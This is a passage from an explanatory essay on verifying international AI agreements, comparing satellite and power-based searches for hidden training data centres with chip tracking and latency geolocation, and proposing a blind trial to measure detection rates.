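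*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly argues that satellite images, including infrared ones, could help to find hidden clusters, especially alongside inspections, but that well-concealed sites and training spread over many small sites would be hard to detect this way.

Dividing a run among more sites gives searchers more chances to find one. If they have a 5 per cent chance of finding each of 20 sites, the formula used for random krypton samples gives a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one. With a 1 per cent chance for each site, that falls to 18 per cent. The formula assumes that the sites are independent, which they probably would not be. They might share suppliers, staff and a design, so one discovery could expose the others. But a disguise that worked at one site would probably work at all of them. Finding one 6 MW site would not prove that it was part of a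 larger run.

How well training works when divided among sites is just as important. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, most of the evidence came from small experiments, and Google's sites had very fast connections. Their 30 per cent figure is illustrative rather than measured. If the real penalty for 20 secret sites were a factor of five, the year-long run would take about four years.

### Tracking chips instead

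Because of these doubts, Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on the chips. Their reasons are that nobody can count on finding every secret data centre, that most data centres do no AI work and may hold other secrets, and that only a few companies can make advanced chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and follow them to a registered site, where cameras would show whether anyone removed them.

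A chip could also report its location by answering a coded message from a server at a known place. The delay would limit how far away the chip could be, because no signal travels faster than light. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, allowing for the round trip. That could show that a chip had left the continent, but not which building it was in. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answer, and Scher and Thiergart think current chips are probably not secure enough.

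This resembles the Bitterfeld calcium more than krypton. Unlike emissions, supply records can reveal a programme before it produces anything. But they help only if analysts believe them, and American analysts did not believe what the calcium showed.

Chip tracking would work much better for future chips than for existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is 5 per cent of the total, more than three times the AI Futures Project's figure. A million H100s could finish the example run in a month. Nobody knows how many of the untraced chips, if any, are in secret projects, and most may belong to small companies.

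Better algorithms also weaken chip tracking, since a violation would need fewer chips. But inspectors who follow every chip from the factory do not need a site to be large enough to notice, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to keep working after searches for hidden sites have failed. It would fail if ordinary gaming chips became good enough, or if a country could build a secret chip factory.

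Few researchers would rely on one method. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check an agreement, including a group for finding covert projects, and Scher and Thiergart also want to watch data-centre construction. The disagreement is mostly about which method should carry the weight, and it depends on what size of project can stay hidden:

| Source | Project | Judgement |
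|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten | One site above 10 MW, not concealed | Mostly detectable |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | One site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, concealed | Cannot be ruled out |
| 404 Media, on Epoch AI's search | Sites below 100 MW | Public sources may miss many |
| Scher and Thiergart | 5,000 chips using 6 MW, concealed by a state | Probably hideable |
| *Introducing Plan A* | All existing chips, under a US–Chinese agreement | 98.5 per cent can be located |

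### A trial that could settle it

None of these judgements comes from a search for sites that someone was trying to hide. The Karlsruhe scientists could say how often krypton sampling worked because they knew what the plant had separated each week. A similar trial for data centres would need a government or a group of companies to supply a secret list of sites between 1 and 100 MW, some disguised. The organisers would tell searchers only the region, then count the sites the searchers found and the ordinary buildings they wrongly flagged. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues called for exercises in which one team tries to evade the checks.

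The trial would need a fair number of sites, because even if searchers found all 30 sites of a given size, the true chance of missing one could still be as high as 10 per cent. Kimpson and colleagues' meter could be tried in the same trial, on a working cluster whose schedule they did not know. They plan to test real training with an external meter but do not yet have the equipment.

Both sides could be right about single sites if searchers find nearly all those above 10 MW and miss most of the smaller ones. Whether heat or power use could reveal a secret training run would then depend on how much efficiency the run loses when it is split among 20 small sites over ordinary network links. A developer with a few thousand chips in each of several places could measure that loss without hiding anything.
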